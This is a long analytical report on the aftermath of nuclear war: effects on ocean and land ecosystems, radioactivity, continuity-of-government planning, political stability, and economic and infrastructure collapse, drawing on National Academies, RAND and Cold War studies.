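Most marine food chains begin with phytoplankton, microscopic algae that live near the surface. Their net primary production is the new growth left after they have met their own energy needs. The National Academies chapter on ecosystems reports that regional wars producing 5 to 47 Tg of soot would reduce this production by 3 to 20 percent across the world's oceans. With 150 Tg, it would fall by nearly half within months and stay 20 to 40 percent below normal for more than four years. In the far North Atlantic, growth would almost stop for a year because there would be little light and deeper mixing would carry algae down into the dark.

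The mixing also brings up nutrients. Twenty years after the war, phytoplankton growth was about 6 percent higher than before, with the largest gains in the tropics and subtropics. Northern seas gained little. Large algae called diatoms thrive in dim, nutrient-rich water, and their sinking remains carry away iron that other algae need.

Cooling would have opposing effects on the seawater chemistry that animals need to build shells and skeletons. At first the surface water would become slightly less acidic, by up to 0.05 pH units on average, which would help them. But colder water absorbs more carbon dioxide. Within a few years this would lower the saturation of aragonite, the mineral in coral skeletons, and make those skeletons easier to dissolve. In the simulations, saturation had not recovered after 15 years. Some of the largest falls were in the Caribbean and the western tropical Pacific,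 which have many coral reefs.

In a fishery model driven by these simulations, the total mass of fish fell by about 20 percent over the ten years after a 150 Tg war, and by the fifteenth year it was about 15 percent higher than it would have been without one. Hungry countries could catch more for a while by fishing harder, but they would then exhaust the stocks. Countries that had let their fisheries recover before the war would have more fish to catch. The model assumes that marine life adapts immediately to the new temperatures, so it may be too optimistic, especially for coastal waters, where people catch most fish and the cooling is strongest.

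The evidence on the oceans is detailed but narrow. It comes from a single Earth system model, which was designed for gradual climate change, and only one study has looked at which kinds of plankton would increase or decline. The National Academies review isn't a fully independent check, because Nicole Lovenduski, a member of its committee, co-authored all four studies that supply the chapter's main ocean results.

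### Forests, grasslands and rivers

On land, cooling would reduce both rainfall and evaporation, so the soil could end up wetter or drier. The committee expects northern forests to grow less, because cold already limits them and their growing season would shrink. Dry grasslands might grow more. After researchers adjusted for rainfall, plants at 296 sites on the American Great Plains grew less in warmer places, which suggests that cooling could help these grasslands.

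The damage from frost would depend on how long the cold lasted. A week at −31°C in New Mexico had no lasting effect on desert plants, since many plants can regrow from seeds or roots. Nobody knows how many cold years would exhaust these reserves. Volcanic eruptions provide little evidence on this because their cooling is too mild and brief. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, for example, cooled the Earth by only 0.5°C for about two years. Its effects on plant growth were mixed, and some plants benefited because the haze scattered sunlight onto shaded leaves.

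Fires would strip vegetation from hillsides and let ash and soil wash into rivers. After some wildfires, the nitrogen and phosphorus leaving the burned land rose to hundreds of times their earlier levels, enough to cause toxic algal blooms and spoil drinking water. The committee thinks the growth of freshwater plants and algae would probably recover in 10 to 30 years. It bases this estimate on volcanic eruptions and wildfires, because nobody has modelled what a nuclear war would do to lakes and rivers.

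How people respond to a nuclear war could damage ecosystems as much as the weather does. If farmers abandoned frozen fields in the north, wild species might move in, but hungry people might also clear tropical forests to plant crops. The National Academies committee warns that this clearance could wipe out more species than the abandoned fields would save. It wants ecologists and social scientists to study farmland abandonment and forest clearance together.

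The committee says the main gap is that nearly all research on ecosystems and climate concerns slow warming. Those results can't be reversed to predict the effects of sudden cooling, which would not give species the time to move or adapt that slow change does. The committee recommends developing new models that can handle abrupt cold, darkness and ultraviolet light, and testing them against real eruptions and cold spells.

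### Fallout, fire and insects

During the Cold War, some ecologists argued that several stresses together would do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Pines are about as sensitive to radiation as people are, while many insects can survive far higher doses. Fallout might kill conifers and insect-eating birds, leaving bark beetles to multiply in the dying trees. The dead wood would burn easily, and after a fire, rain would wash soil from the bare slopes. In the 1960s, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State tested part of this argument by exposing a forest to gamma rays, and found that the pines died at doses the oaks survived.

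A 1975 National Academy of Sciences study concluded that a large nuclear war might do irreversible damage to the environment, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The office illustrated its summary with a chestnut tree in Nagasaki that had put out new leaves two months after the explosion. The tree shows that plants close to an explosion can survive, but it is weak evidence about what would happen to a continent of burned forest.

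Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the National Academies committee found that most Earth system models cannot represent the combined effects of stresses such as ultraviolet light and changing ocean chemistry. The argument remains plausible, and estimates of the damage could be too low if they treat each stress separately.

### Radioactivity and the example of Chernobyl

Dangerous fallout would cover a large area but a small part of the planet. Willis and colleagues cite an estimate by the physicist Bernard Feld that a ground burst with 1 Mt of fission yield would leave a lethal dose for unprotected people across about 2,500 square kilometres. If all 815 Mt in the committee's US-Russian scenario came from fission in ground bursts whose plumes didn't overlap, the lethal area would be about 2 million square kilometres, or 1.4 percent of the Earth's land. The real area would be smaller,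 because part of the yield comes from fusion and many warheads would explode in the air. Mammals and conifers inside the plumes would be at serious risk. Some contamination would last for decades, because caesium-137, a major long-lived fission product, loses half its radioactivity every 30 years.

The 1986 accident at the Chernobyl power station, in what is now Ukraine, shows how a landscape contaminated by radiation can change. Radiation killed the pines nearest the reactor within weeks, and birches later replaced them. Large mammals flourished after the authorities moved people out. Surveys in the Belarusian part of the exclusion zone found about as many elk, deer and wild boar as in uncontaminated reserves, and many more wolves. Some researchers have found fewer birds and insects in the most radioactive places, though others dispute this.

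These surveys show that large animals can maintain their numbers in a contaminated area that people have left. They don't show that the radiation is harmless, because the absence of hunting and farming may outweigh its effects, and animals can move in from cleaner land nearby. A nuclear war could also cause nuclear winter, ozone loss and hunting by hungry people, none of which occurred at Chernobyl.

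Much less radiation would reach the rest of the world. Fallout from 92 Mt of fission in weapons tests gave people an average dose of about 0.1 rem, according to figures in Willis and colleagues' report. At the same ratio, 815 Mt would give about 0.9 rem, hundreds of times less than a lethal dose. Part of the exposure would continue for millennia. Neutrons from nuclear explosions turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, which has a half-life of 5,730 years and enters every living thing through photosynthesis. By the mid-1960s, tests had nearly doubled the carbon-14 in the Northern Hemisphere's air. The level then fell as plants and oceans absorbed the excess, and ecologists saw no widespread damage from the increase.

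### How severe would the damage be?

A regional war that put 5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere would probably cause significant global degradation on RAND's scale for ecosystem instability. The damage would last about a decade and come mostly from ozone loss. Larger regional wars would also leave the ocean colder for decades. If the fires lifted only hundredths of a teragram of soot that high, as the Los Alamos results suggest, the damage would be regional, mainly to burned land, polluted rivers and areas of heavy fallout.

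The full-scale war comes closest to RAND's third level, a shift to a different kind of ecosystem, and some of its effects would last for centuries. But Harrison and colleagues expect most of the ocean to return very slowly to its old state, and only the Arctic sea ice to settle into a new one. None of these simulations shows ecosystems being destroyed worldwide, though some marine animals that live in only one area could go extinct, even though the plankton would later recover.

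## Would governments keep functioning?

After a nuclear war, people would depend mostly on a government to ration grain, move it to hungry districts and tell them when it is safe to go outdoors. The evidence on whether a government would survive comes from declassified plans, a few exercises, and wars and disasters that did much less damage than a nuclear war could.

### How a war would damage a government

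Willis and colleagues expect each side to try to disrupt or destroy the other's government. After a missile launch, leaders would probably have no more than tens of minutes to escape, and they might have no warning if an enemy had smuggled a bomb into the capital. Leaders who reached a bunker would still need thousands of officials elsewhere to be alive, at work and able to receive orders.

If communications broke down, a surviving government might not know what had happened. On 6 August 1945, officials in Tokyo realised that something was wrong in Hiroshima because their lines to the city had gone dead, and it took them many hours to learn why. After a larger attack, a government might be unable to reach dozens of cities at once, and an electromagnetic pulse could cut communications with places that no bomb had hit.

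Lost records would cause trouble for much longer. In 1973 a fire at a US government records centre near St Louis destroyed at least 16 million military personnel files, and veterans have had to piece together proof of their service ever since. A war could destroy tax rolls, land titles and ration lists. It would also cut revenue, because governments collect much of their tax from wages, sales and profits in big cities.

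### The dispute over targeting leaders

Some strategists think that threatening an enemy's leaders personally is the best way to deter them. A ruler who would accept the deaths of millions of citizens might still fear losing his own life or power. Others reply that if the leaders die, there may be nobody left to negotiate an end to the war.

Threatening to kill leaders can also lead them to take dangerous precautions. They might allow junior commanders to launch weapons, or launch early themselves while they still can. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to let a small crew in a bunker order retaliation if the leadership was dead. Against such a system, killing the leaders would not prevent a counterattack and could remove the only people able to call it off.

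The US National Security Council, which advises the president, concluded in a 1980 paper that a major Soviet strike on American forces would almost certainly also target command centres and the president. It considered a strike on the leadership alone very unlikely, because that would not achieve Soviet war aims. The council had little direct evidence about Soviet plans for an intercontinental war and relied mainly on Soviet doctrine for wars in Europe.

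The argument for targeting leaders is weaker during a war than before one, because both sides then need leaders who can agree to stop and make their forces obey. An attacker could therefore spare the enemy's leaders. But military headquarters are often in or near the capital, so a strike on the headquarters might kill the leaders anyway.

### The American plans

Continuity of government means keeping lawful government working through a catastrophe. In the United States, the plans begin with the line of succession to the presidency. Relyea's *Continuity of Government* (2003), written for the Congressional Research Service, describes the order as the vice president, the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet secretaries. Each federal agency must also identify its essential work, set out a chain of command and delegate authority, so that officials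 can act when their superiors are dead or unreachable.

The government also built sites it could relocate to. For three decades it kept a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia, until the *Washington Post* revealed it in 1992. The National Security Council had warned in 1980 that the locations of the main relocation sites were public and that the Soviet Union would probably use as many warheads as it took to destroy them.

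Planners therefore turned to dispersing the president's potential successors. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, false alarms of nuclear attack in November 1979 and June 1980 had increased the Carter administration's worries about command and communications. On 30 June 1980, President Carter signed *Presidential Directive/NSC–58* (1980), a secret order that the office has since published. It called for a presidency that could survive repeated attacks, command the armed forces, negotiate with enemies and allies, and run the country during the war and the recovery. The system was to support at least five successors by 1984 and at least ten by the late 1980s.

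A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If each of n successors has the same chance p of surviving, and their fates are independent, then

chance that at least one survives = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each successor has a 20 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 67 percent with five successors and 89 percent with ten. These figures are too optimistic if one leaked list or one broken radio network could put all of them out of action.

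The 1980 paper compared ways of keeping a successor alive and working for 30 days.

| Option | Chance of survival | Endurance | Ability to do the job | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine | High | Good | Poor | High |
| Surface ship | Low to moderate | Good | Poor to moderate | High |
| Prepared site on land, staying put | Low to moderate | Good | Good | Moderate to very high |
| Ordinary building, staying put | Low | Good | Good | Very low |
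| Moving between ordinary buildings | High | Moderate to good | Moderate to good | Low to moderate |
| Convoy always on the move | High | Poor | Poor | High |

The safest places are often the worst to govern from. A submarine survives by staying hidden, but a president aboard would have to send many messages, which could reveal its position. The council's staff preferred moving a small team between motels, schools and armouries, though they called this a starting point and not a definitive analysis.

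Congress is harder to replace than the president. State governors can appoint temporary senators where state law allows it, but the Constitution requires elections to fill seats in the House. Both chambers define a quorum as a majority of the members who are "chosen, sworn and living", so a few survivors could legally do business if the rest had died. If many members were alive but too badly injured to attend, there might be no quorum. In 2003 a private commission proposed a constitutional amendment to allow temporary appointments, but the country has not adopted one. A 2005 law requires states to hold special elections within 49 days if more than 100 House seats are empty, which would be very difficult in a state full of evacuees.

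### What exercises and emergencies have shown

In June 1977, officials tested the plan for a surprise attack by evacuating a stand-in for the attorney general by helicopter. He was in the air eight minutes after leaving the office, but an official responsible for the plan thought a nuclear explosion would still have destroyed the helicopter. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast would have left even less time. The same official warned that most agencies with essential duties might falter in a crisis because their emergency plans were inadequate.

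A larger exercise, Nine Lives, ran for three days in May 1980. The head of FEMA called it very successful, but he listed problems with almost every part of the system in his letter to Carter. Lawyers needed to clarify the rules of succession. Communications at the dispersal sites were too weak, the successors needed more support there, and officials lacked a good procedure for deciding whom to send away and when. Helicopters were again a concern. In a covering memo, *Emergency Procedures for Presidential Succession*, national security adviser Brzezinski (1980) told Carter that he could now disperse five potential successors with small teams, which would greatly reduce the danger from a strike on the leadership.

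It could be legally unclear who was president. A surviving cabinet secretary might start acting as president, and then the Speaker, who has a better claim, might be found alive a day later. Carter's directive asked FEMA to develop ways of locating dispersed successors and proving who they were. Without such methods, a general who received orders from two people claiming to be president would have to decide whose to follow.

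Spending on the plans grew in the 1980s. For every dollar FEMA spent preparing for natural disasters, it spent $12 on nuclear war and continuity programmes, according to The Week's *Washington's secret Doomsday plans*. Planners also kept a secret list of former officials who could replace those killed. Their experience would be useful, but citizens who had never heard of the list might not accept their authority.

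The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 were a real but small test of whether the US government could keep functioning. The government activated its continuity plan, according to the encyclopedia entry *Continuity of government*. The commission that investigated the attacks found that President Bush had trouble keeping a telephone line open from his aircraft, and that an order allowing fighters to shoot down hijacked airliners never reached the pilots. These problems arose even though no leader had died and almost the whole national telephone network was intact.

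### Britain's plans

Britain is much smaller, so its leaders would have had less warning and fewer places to hide. In the late 1950s the government built a headquarters for about 4,000 people in an old stone quarry at Corsham, in Wiltshire. By the late 1960s planners no longer trusted a single site and decided to split ministers and officials into several groups. They also expected to lose contact with much of the country, so regional commissioners in protected headquarters would have taken over most of the powers of central government, including control of food, labour and the police, until the regions could be reunited.

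The plan depended on local councils, but in 1982 the government called off a civil defence exercise named Hard Rock after many councils refused to take part. Some refused because they thought the exercise made nuclear war seem survivable. Councils might cooperate more in a real emergency, but they would have had less practice.

Each new British prime minister writes sealed letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear missile submarines what to do if the government has been destroyed. The letters cover whether to retaliate, but they don't help anyone on land run a hospital or a ration office.

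### How people and officials behave

Hiroshima lost much of its local government in the atomic bombing. The bomb killed the mayor, Senkichi Awaya, and destroyed or burned out most public buildings. The governor of the prefecture survived because he was away on business, and he returned that evening to organise relief. Army units from the port of Ujina, at the edge of the city, did much of the early rescue work. Power returned to some districts the next day. The Bank of Japan's branch reopened after two days, and some trams were running after three days.

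This recovery shows that people will go back to work in terrible conditions. But Hiroshima was one city in a country whose government still functioned. Surrounding towns sent food and medical teams, and the war ended nine days after the bombing. If an attack destroyed fifty cities, neighbouring towns might have no help to send.

Research on other disasters also finds more cooperation than panic. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli helped found the Disaster Research Center in Ohio in 1963. The US civil defence programme provided early funding to learn how people would behave in a nuclear attack. Quarantelli and his colleagues found that panicked flight was rare after earthquakes, floods and explosions. People mostly helped relatives and neighbours, and emergency workers seldom abandoned their posts. One exception came after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when nearly 250 New Orleans police officers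 were absent without permission, many of them with flooded homes and missing families.

Officials can make a disaster worse by expecting the public to panic. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess called this "elite panic" in 2008, in which leaders who fear the public withhold information or treat survivors as a threat. After Hurricane Katrina, exaggerated rumours of violence slowed some relief work.

Radiation makes these findings less certain. In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. His advice covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. Most drove calmly to stay with friends or relatives. After an attack, leaving as a precaution could block roads and put families in the open when the fallout was most dangerous.

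The National Academies review is more pessimistic about public behaviour, expecting more panic, hoarding and medical shortages than in the COVID-19 pandemic. The two views can be reconciled, because buying extra food is sensible for each family even if it empties the shops, and people who share with neighbours may still turn away strangers. The review warns that fear of radiation and pressure on supplies could set host communities against evacuees, and that violence could force evacuees to flee again. It acknowledges that researchers can't yet predict how people would behave or when accumulating failures would cause a society to break down.

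### Hunger, unrest and state failure

Rising food prices cause unrest. In 2015 the economist Marc Bellemare reported this effect after comparing monthly food prices with reports of unrest from 1990 to 2011, using natural disasters to separate it from the effect of unrest on prices. In April 2008, after a week of food riots, Haiti's senate dismissed the prime minister.

Riots do not necessarily lead to the collapse of a state, though. Famine in Ethiopia helped bring down Emperor Haile Selassie in 1974, but the Chinese Communist Party stayed in power through a famine that killed tens of millions between 1959 and 1961, and North Korea's rulers survived one in the 1990s. Starving people are often too weak to rebel, and a government that controls the remaining food can reward soldiers and officials for their loyalty.

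Jack Goldstone and colleagues published a model in 2010 that forecast civil wars and other political crises up to two years ahead with about 80 percent accuracy. It needed only four factors: the type of regime, infant mortality, state discrimination and armed conflict in neighbouring countries. Food prices were not among them. A nuclear war could worsen at least two of the four in many countries at once, but the model is based on data from 1955 to 2003, when a failing state usually had stable ones nearby. The price studies are limited in a similar way, because they cover much smaller rises than the tenfold increases that some models predict after a severe loss of sunlight.

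### Countries that nobody attacked

Most governments would survive even a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, with no explosions on their territory. Many of their populations would still face hunger, especially in poor countries that import their grain. Governments there would have to choose between letting food prices rise, which risks riots, and paying for subsidies with money they might not have.

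Refugees would add to the strain. The National Academies review warns that even one nuclear explosion could put serious pressure on the aid system, and that several would be catastrophic for people who already depend on it. When floods displaced 6.4 million people in Pakistan in 2022, other countries pledged more than $1.7 billion. After a nuclear war, donors might keep their money and food for their own citizens.

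Borders would probably close quickly. About a million refugees and migrants reached Europe by sea in 2015, and several countries in its passport-free zone responded by bringing back border checks. Many times more people could flee a war between India and Pakistan, and neighbouring countries might also fear contamination. Closing a border would protect a country's food supply in the short run but trap people in places that could not feed them.

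New wars are harder to predict. A country might seize a neighbour's grain or a shared river, or attack a rival that a great power could no longer protect. But hunger might also leave armies without the fuel and money to fight. No study gives a good estimate of which effect would be stronger.

### Emergency rule

A government might have good reasons to take extraordinary powers. If shops sold scarce food at market prices, the poor would starve first, so officials would need to seize stocks and ration them. They would also need people to bury the dead, clear roads and work in contaminated places, and few would do this for wages if money bought nothing. The Soviet Union used about 600,000 people to clean up after Chernobyl, many of them military reservists under orders. Britain, a democracy, also conscripted nearly 48,000 young men into its coal mines from 1943.

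Officials draft legal orders in advance for American presidents to use when an emergency disrupts normal government, according to Vice's *Emergency Action Documents Show How the White House Plans for Apocalypse*. In 1977 the set for a general nuclear war had 20 documents, which covered the use of troops to keep order, censorship of international communications and a new office to manage resources and prices. One would have suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge imprisonment in court, though only if absolutely necessary and without martial law. Relyea notes that where federal courts could not function, a president might temporarily declare martial law and let military tribunals hold trials.

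Temporary powers can outlast their purpose. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 and kept them until 1952, although it held a free election in 1945 and gave up most of its wartime powers. Egypt declared a state of emergency after President Sadat was assassinated in 1981 and renewed it until 2012. Rulers would have better excuses for keeping such powers after a nuclear war than either country had, because food might be short for a decade, voter rolls might be destroyed, and the army might be the only national organisation still working. Rationing that was fair and necessary in the second year could be used to punish opponents by the tenth.

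### Would states hold or fail?

The argument that governments would keep functioning after a nuclear war rests on the losses some have survived. By late 1941 the Soviet Union had lost territory that was home to about 40 percent of its people, and it had moved much of its government from Moscow to Kuibyshev, 800 km to the east. It lost about 27 million people in the war but still won. Large countries also have many layers of government. The United States, for example, has 50 states with their own governors and courts. Even in the National Academies' largest scenario, most warheads explode away from large towns, so many local officials would survive the first day.

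One reason to think governments would fail is that a nuclear war could destroy a country's capital, main ports and largest cities in an afternoon and leave no ally able to help. Soviet losses in the Second World War built up over four years, while allies sent food and trucks, and factories beyond the Urals kept working. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti was a single disaster in a small country, and the rest of the world sent aid, but damage to roads, communications and government buildings still hampered the emergency response, and the number of homeless people overwhelmed the authorities.

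Which case is stronger probably depends on the scale of the war. After a regional war like the committee's, the Indian state would probably survive. Pakistan would be in more danger because it has fewer large cities and less territory. After a full-scale attack on cities, somebody would probably still have a legal claim to be president, because an attack is unlikely to kill ten successors in different places, but governing would be much harder. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that planners can prepare to preserve a government but can't foresee the economic and social problems of recovery well enough to plan for them in detail. Many survivors might in practice be governed by whoever controlled the nearest grain store, whether a county council, a mayor or an army unit. A distant president without food, fuel or pay to send would have little power over these local authorities.

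## What would happen to economies and infrastructure?

A nuclear attack could destroy a much larger share of a country's industry than of its population, because refineries, ports and power stations are concentrated in comparatively few places. Cold War researchers variously predicted that the US economy would recover from a large attack within a decade, in about fifty years, or never. They disagreed mainly about whether the surviving factories could get fuel, electricity and money that people would accept.

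### Why industry is easier to destroy than a population

In the mid-1960s Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon analyst, calculated how large a retaliatory strike the United States needed to deter the Soviet Union. According to Willis and colleagues, he found that 400 Mt would kill about 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 50 percent of Soviet industry. The gap between industrial and population losses was even wider in figures that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave Congress in 1968, in which 100 Mt would kill 15 percent of the population and destroy 59 percent of industry. Increasing the strike to 1,600 Mt would raise the industrial loss only to 77 percent, because the first warheads would already have hit the main factory cities.

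Enthoven measured industry by factory floor space, which is a poor guide to what a country could produce after a war. Machine tools often survive when a roof collapses, and an undamaged factory is useless without electricity or parts. In the winter of 1944–45, Allied bombing of railways stopped coal from leaving the Ruhr, and German arms production collapsed even though many factories were still standing.

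An attacker could aim for this result by hitting an industry that many others depend on. The Office of Technology Assessment studied a hypothetical Soviet attack on American oil refineries with only ten missiles, each carrying several warheads. It estimated that the attack would destroy about two-thirds of the country's refining capacity and kill some 5 million people, a little over 2 percent of the population.

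How much the rest of the economy would shrink depends on how easily other things can replace fuel. If every industry needs a fixed amount of each input, the scarcest one sets the limit:

output = the smallest of (input available / input needed per unit of output)

If an economy needs a fixed amount of fuel for each unit of output, a third of the fuel produces a third of the output, however many factories survive. In many economic models, inputs can instead replace one another, and output varies with fuel raised to the power of fuel's share of costs. If that share is 5 percent, output falls to 0.33^0.05, or 95 percent of normal. The same attack therefore reduces output by 67 percent under the first assumption and 5 percent under the second. The real loss would be somewhere in between, because a government could ban leisure driving to save diesel for tractors, but nothing could quickly replace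 the diesel that tractors need.

The Second World War provides evidence for both views. American bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt in 1943, expecting to cripple German arms production, but the Germans used up stocks, redesigned machines and moved production elsewhere. But attacks on synthetic fuel plants in 1944 cut the plants' output of aviation fuel from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September, and the Luftwaffe could not find a substitute.

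In 1987, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Nuclear Crash*, the most pessimistic Cold War study of bottlenecks. It modelled the links between industries without assuming that supply and demand would return to balance, according to *Global Nuclear Effects*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams, 2025). One scenario used 240 weapons against the US energy industry. The study concluded that losing industries such as refining would disrupt transport and the rest of the economy so badly that most Americans would starve and the survivors would live at a "near-medieval" level for decades.

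That result probably depends heavily on how little substitution the model allowed. But the more optimistic studies allowed too much, and an attacker would have targeted refineries because they are hard to replace.

### Electromagnetic pulse and the power grid

The electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion begins when gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules. As the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths, the electrons give off a very brief, intense radio pulse. This pulse can damage microelectronics, including the relays that protect power lines. A slower pulse follows as the explosion disturbs the magnetic field. It lasts seconds to minutes, and the currents it drives through long power lines can overheat the large transformers at their ends.

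The fast pulse reaches everything in line of sight of the explosion. For a burst at height h above an Earth of radius R, the distance to the horizon is roughly

d = √(2 × R × h)

which gives about 700 km for a burst at 40 km and 2,250 km for one at 400 km. A single weapon high above Kansas could therefore expose nearly all of the contiguous United States, though the pulse would be much weaker in some places than in others.

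The direct evidence on the effects of electromagnetic pulse dates from 1962, when the United States exploded a 1.4 Mt weapon 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The pulse was unexpectedly large and put out some of the streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away, but most of the islands' electrical system kept working. Scouras describes how the test also filled the radiation belts around the Earth with electrons, which gradually destroyed the commercial satellites then in low orbit. The 1963 test ban prohibited further tests of this kind, so nobody has exposed a modern grid full of microchips to a pulse like the one from a nuclear explosion.

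A commission that Congress set up to study electromagnetic pulse attacks reported in 2008 that one could bring the US economy to a near-total standstill. The main fear is that many large transformers would fail at once. Manufacturers build most of them to order, and a replacement can take more than a year. Transformer factories that lost power would also stop production.

The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, reached the milder conclusion in 2019 that a high-altitude burst could black out several states at once, but that the slow pulse would probably damage few large transformers. Critics replied that the institute had assumed too weak a pulse. Scouras, who worked on the congressional commission's staff, complains that people often misread its report, which concluded that a catastrophe could follow an attack, not that one would. He thinks the effects could range from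 minor disturbances to the complete collapse of the grid.

Solar storms, which produce currents similar to those from the slow pulse, give some support to the milder view. A storm in March 1989 blacked out Quebec, but most customers had power again after nine hours. But solar storms have no fast pulse, so they can't show what would happen if thousands of relays and control computers failed at once. A regional blackout of days or weeks seems more likely than a national one lasting a year, at least if the attacker used one weapon and bombed nothing on the ground. After a full-scale war, repair crews might have no usable roads or spare parts, so damage that normally takes a week to fix could last for months.

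### From a power cut to a smaller harvest

A long power cut would soon cause a fuel shortage. Refineries, pipelines and filling stations need electricity, and many power stations need gas from pipelines. During a cold spell in Texas in February 2021, utilities cut power to protect the grid, but this disconnected some of the equipment that supplied gas to power stations and lengthened the blackouts. The National Academies review warns that a breakdown in the energy system could also disable water, food, health and communications systems in unpredictable ways.

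Shortages of fuel and electricity would disrupt farming. Factories make nitrogen fertilizer by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually from natural gas, at high temperature and pressure. About half of the world's people eat food that depends on this process. Irrigation pumps would stop without electricity or diesel. Tractors and combine harvesters would stop once farmers ran out of fuel, and lorries could not bring seed and pesticide to farms or take grain away.

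*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates how much crop yields would fall without the inputs that depend on industry. It uses a statistical model of how maize, rice, soybean and wheat yields vary around the world with fertilizer, pesticides, machinery and irrigation. In the first year, while farmers could ration existing stocks, modeled yields fell by 15 to 37 percent, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, losses rose to 35 to 48 percent. The worst-affected places, including parts of Europe and the Americas, lost up to 75 percent. Most African countries lost less because their farmers already use little fertilizer or machinery.

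These losses assume that infrastructure fails worldwide, which is harsher than most nuclear war scenarios justify. But they may be too low for rich countries that do lose their infrastructure, because the model compares places that farm with different amounts of industrial help and can't fully capture what happens when that help disappears in one season. Farmers in Iowa, for example, have no oxen, and few have ever harvested by hand.

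The effects of cold would come on top. The National Academies review points out that the standard crop-loss estimates for a regional war leave out shortages of labour, fuel, fertilizer and seed. If cold reduced a harvest by 11 percent and missing inputs reduced it by 40 percent, and the two effects were independent, the remaining harvest would be

0.89 × 0.60 = 0.53

or just over half of normal. The true loss might be somewhat smaller, because a crop that cold has already stunted makes less use of fertilizer. After a war confined to South Asia, most exporting countries would still have working power stations and fertilizer plants, so this calculation would apply mainly to India and Pakistan. After a full-scale war it could apply to North America, Europe and Russia, which normally export much of the world's grain. A country far from the explosions could also lose yields if it imported its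 fertilizer from one of them.

### Trade, finance and insurance

About 70 percent of international trade now involves supply chains that span several countries, and many firms keep few spare parts because they expect deliveries just when they need them. Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security at the University of York, argues in his October 2026 white paper on cascading disasters for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that governments should make such systems more resilient as well as try to prevent nuclear use. He draws on research into systemic risk and the collapse of civilizations.

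Other experts also worry about failures that spread from one system to another. Cremades (2026) reports on a survey in the journal *One Earth* that ranked 15 emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophe. Cascading failures of the food system came third, and the collapse of trade networks after the destruction of key hubs came eleventh. The ranking reflects expert concern and includes no estimate of how much trade would stop.

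Even small disruptions can have wide economic effects. In 2010, ash from an Icelandic volcano destroyed almost nothing but grounded more than 100,000 flights and cost airlines over $1.7 billion. A war that wrecked Karachi and Mumbai would close two major ports for much longer than the ash grounded flights, and shipowners might keep vessels out of neighbouring ports for fear of further attacks. Trade links spread these shocks, but they also let countries switch suppliers. Much of world trade could find another route if Singapore, Rotterdam and Los Angeles still worked, but not if many ports were attacked at once.

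Economists can't yet say how large a war would have to be to overwhelm these alternatives. The National Academies committee found that most economic models, like those used to study climate change, assume that economies adjust gradually and that supply and demand stay close to balance. Such models are poorly suited to a week when ports close and millions of people flee. Stoutland and colleagues add that most older studies considered large attacks on the United States and paid little attention to limited wars or to countries that weren't attacked.

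Banking could fail even where buildings survived. New York, London and Shanghai hold stock exchanges, clearing systems and bank records that people in other places rely on. Many banks keep copies of their data elsewhere, but the copies are useless without electricity and telecommunications. If card payments stopped, people would turn to cash and then perhaps to barter. A 1982 Cato Institute study also predicted widespread loan defaults and unpaid wages, and raised the problem of establishing who owned a factory if the records had burned. Backups have since made the loss of records less likely, but a payment failure would now be more disruptive because people use less cash.

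Share prices are a poor guide to the likely damage from a nuclear war, because investors gain nothing by selling if a war would kill everyone. A 2022 University of Chicago study found that during the Cuban missile crisis, shares in firms based near likely targets fell further than others, but the market as a whole fell little given how much the public feared war. After Russia invaded Ukraine, one research firm put the chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war at 10 percent and still advised its clients to stay in the market.

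Insurers mostly exclude nuclear war from their policies because they could not pay the claims. Owners of destroyed homes and factories would therefore depend on the government for compensation when the government had lost much of its tax revenue.

### What "hundreds of trillions of dollars" could mean

Willis and colleagues write that nuclear war could destroy "hundreds of trillions of dollars" of economic value. They give no calculation or source, and don't say whether the figure covers destroyed property, lost production or both. World output was $116.6 trillion in 2023, so even $200 trillion would be more than 20 months of output at that rate.

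Destroyed property alone would probably not reach that level. Suppose the countries under attack produce half of the world's output, own buildings and equipment worth three times what they produce in a year, and lose half of them. The loss would be about $87 trillion. Lost production could add much more. If output falls by a share f and climbs back in a straight line over T years, then

lost production = ½ × f × T × yearly output

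| Fall in world output | Years to recover | Lost production ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 58 |
| 30% | 20 | 350 |
| 50% | 40 | 1,170 |

The RAND figure is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude for a severe war followed by a recovery over about two decades. It looks too high for a regional war with little climate cooling, and too low for a collapse lasting generations. Adding the property loss to the production loss would double-count some of the damage, because a factory's value comes from what it will produce. Dollar figures lose much of their meaning in a famine, because relative prices change so much that a sack of wheat may be worth more than a car.

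### Evidence that economies can recover

Most Cold War studies predicted that the US economy would recover. In 1973 the economists Dresch and Baum calculated that national output could return to 80 percent of its former level within nine years of a 500 Mt attack. A 1987 review for the Federal Emergency Management Agency concluded that recovery could take only a few years, even after a large exchange. According to the Cato study, 40 or 50 years was a more reasonable estimate, if recovery was possible at all.

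Differences in the rate of growth after the war explain much of this range. An economy that has shrunk to 40 percent of its former size needs 12 years to recover if it grows by 8 percent a year, and 46 years if it grows by 2 percent. West Germany managed about 8 percent a year in the 1950s. Most of the optimistic studies assumed that property rights, courts and markets would still work, which is doubtful where the state had broken down.

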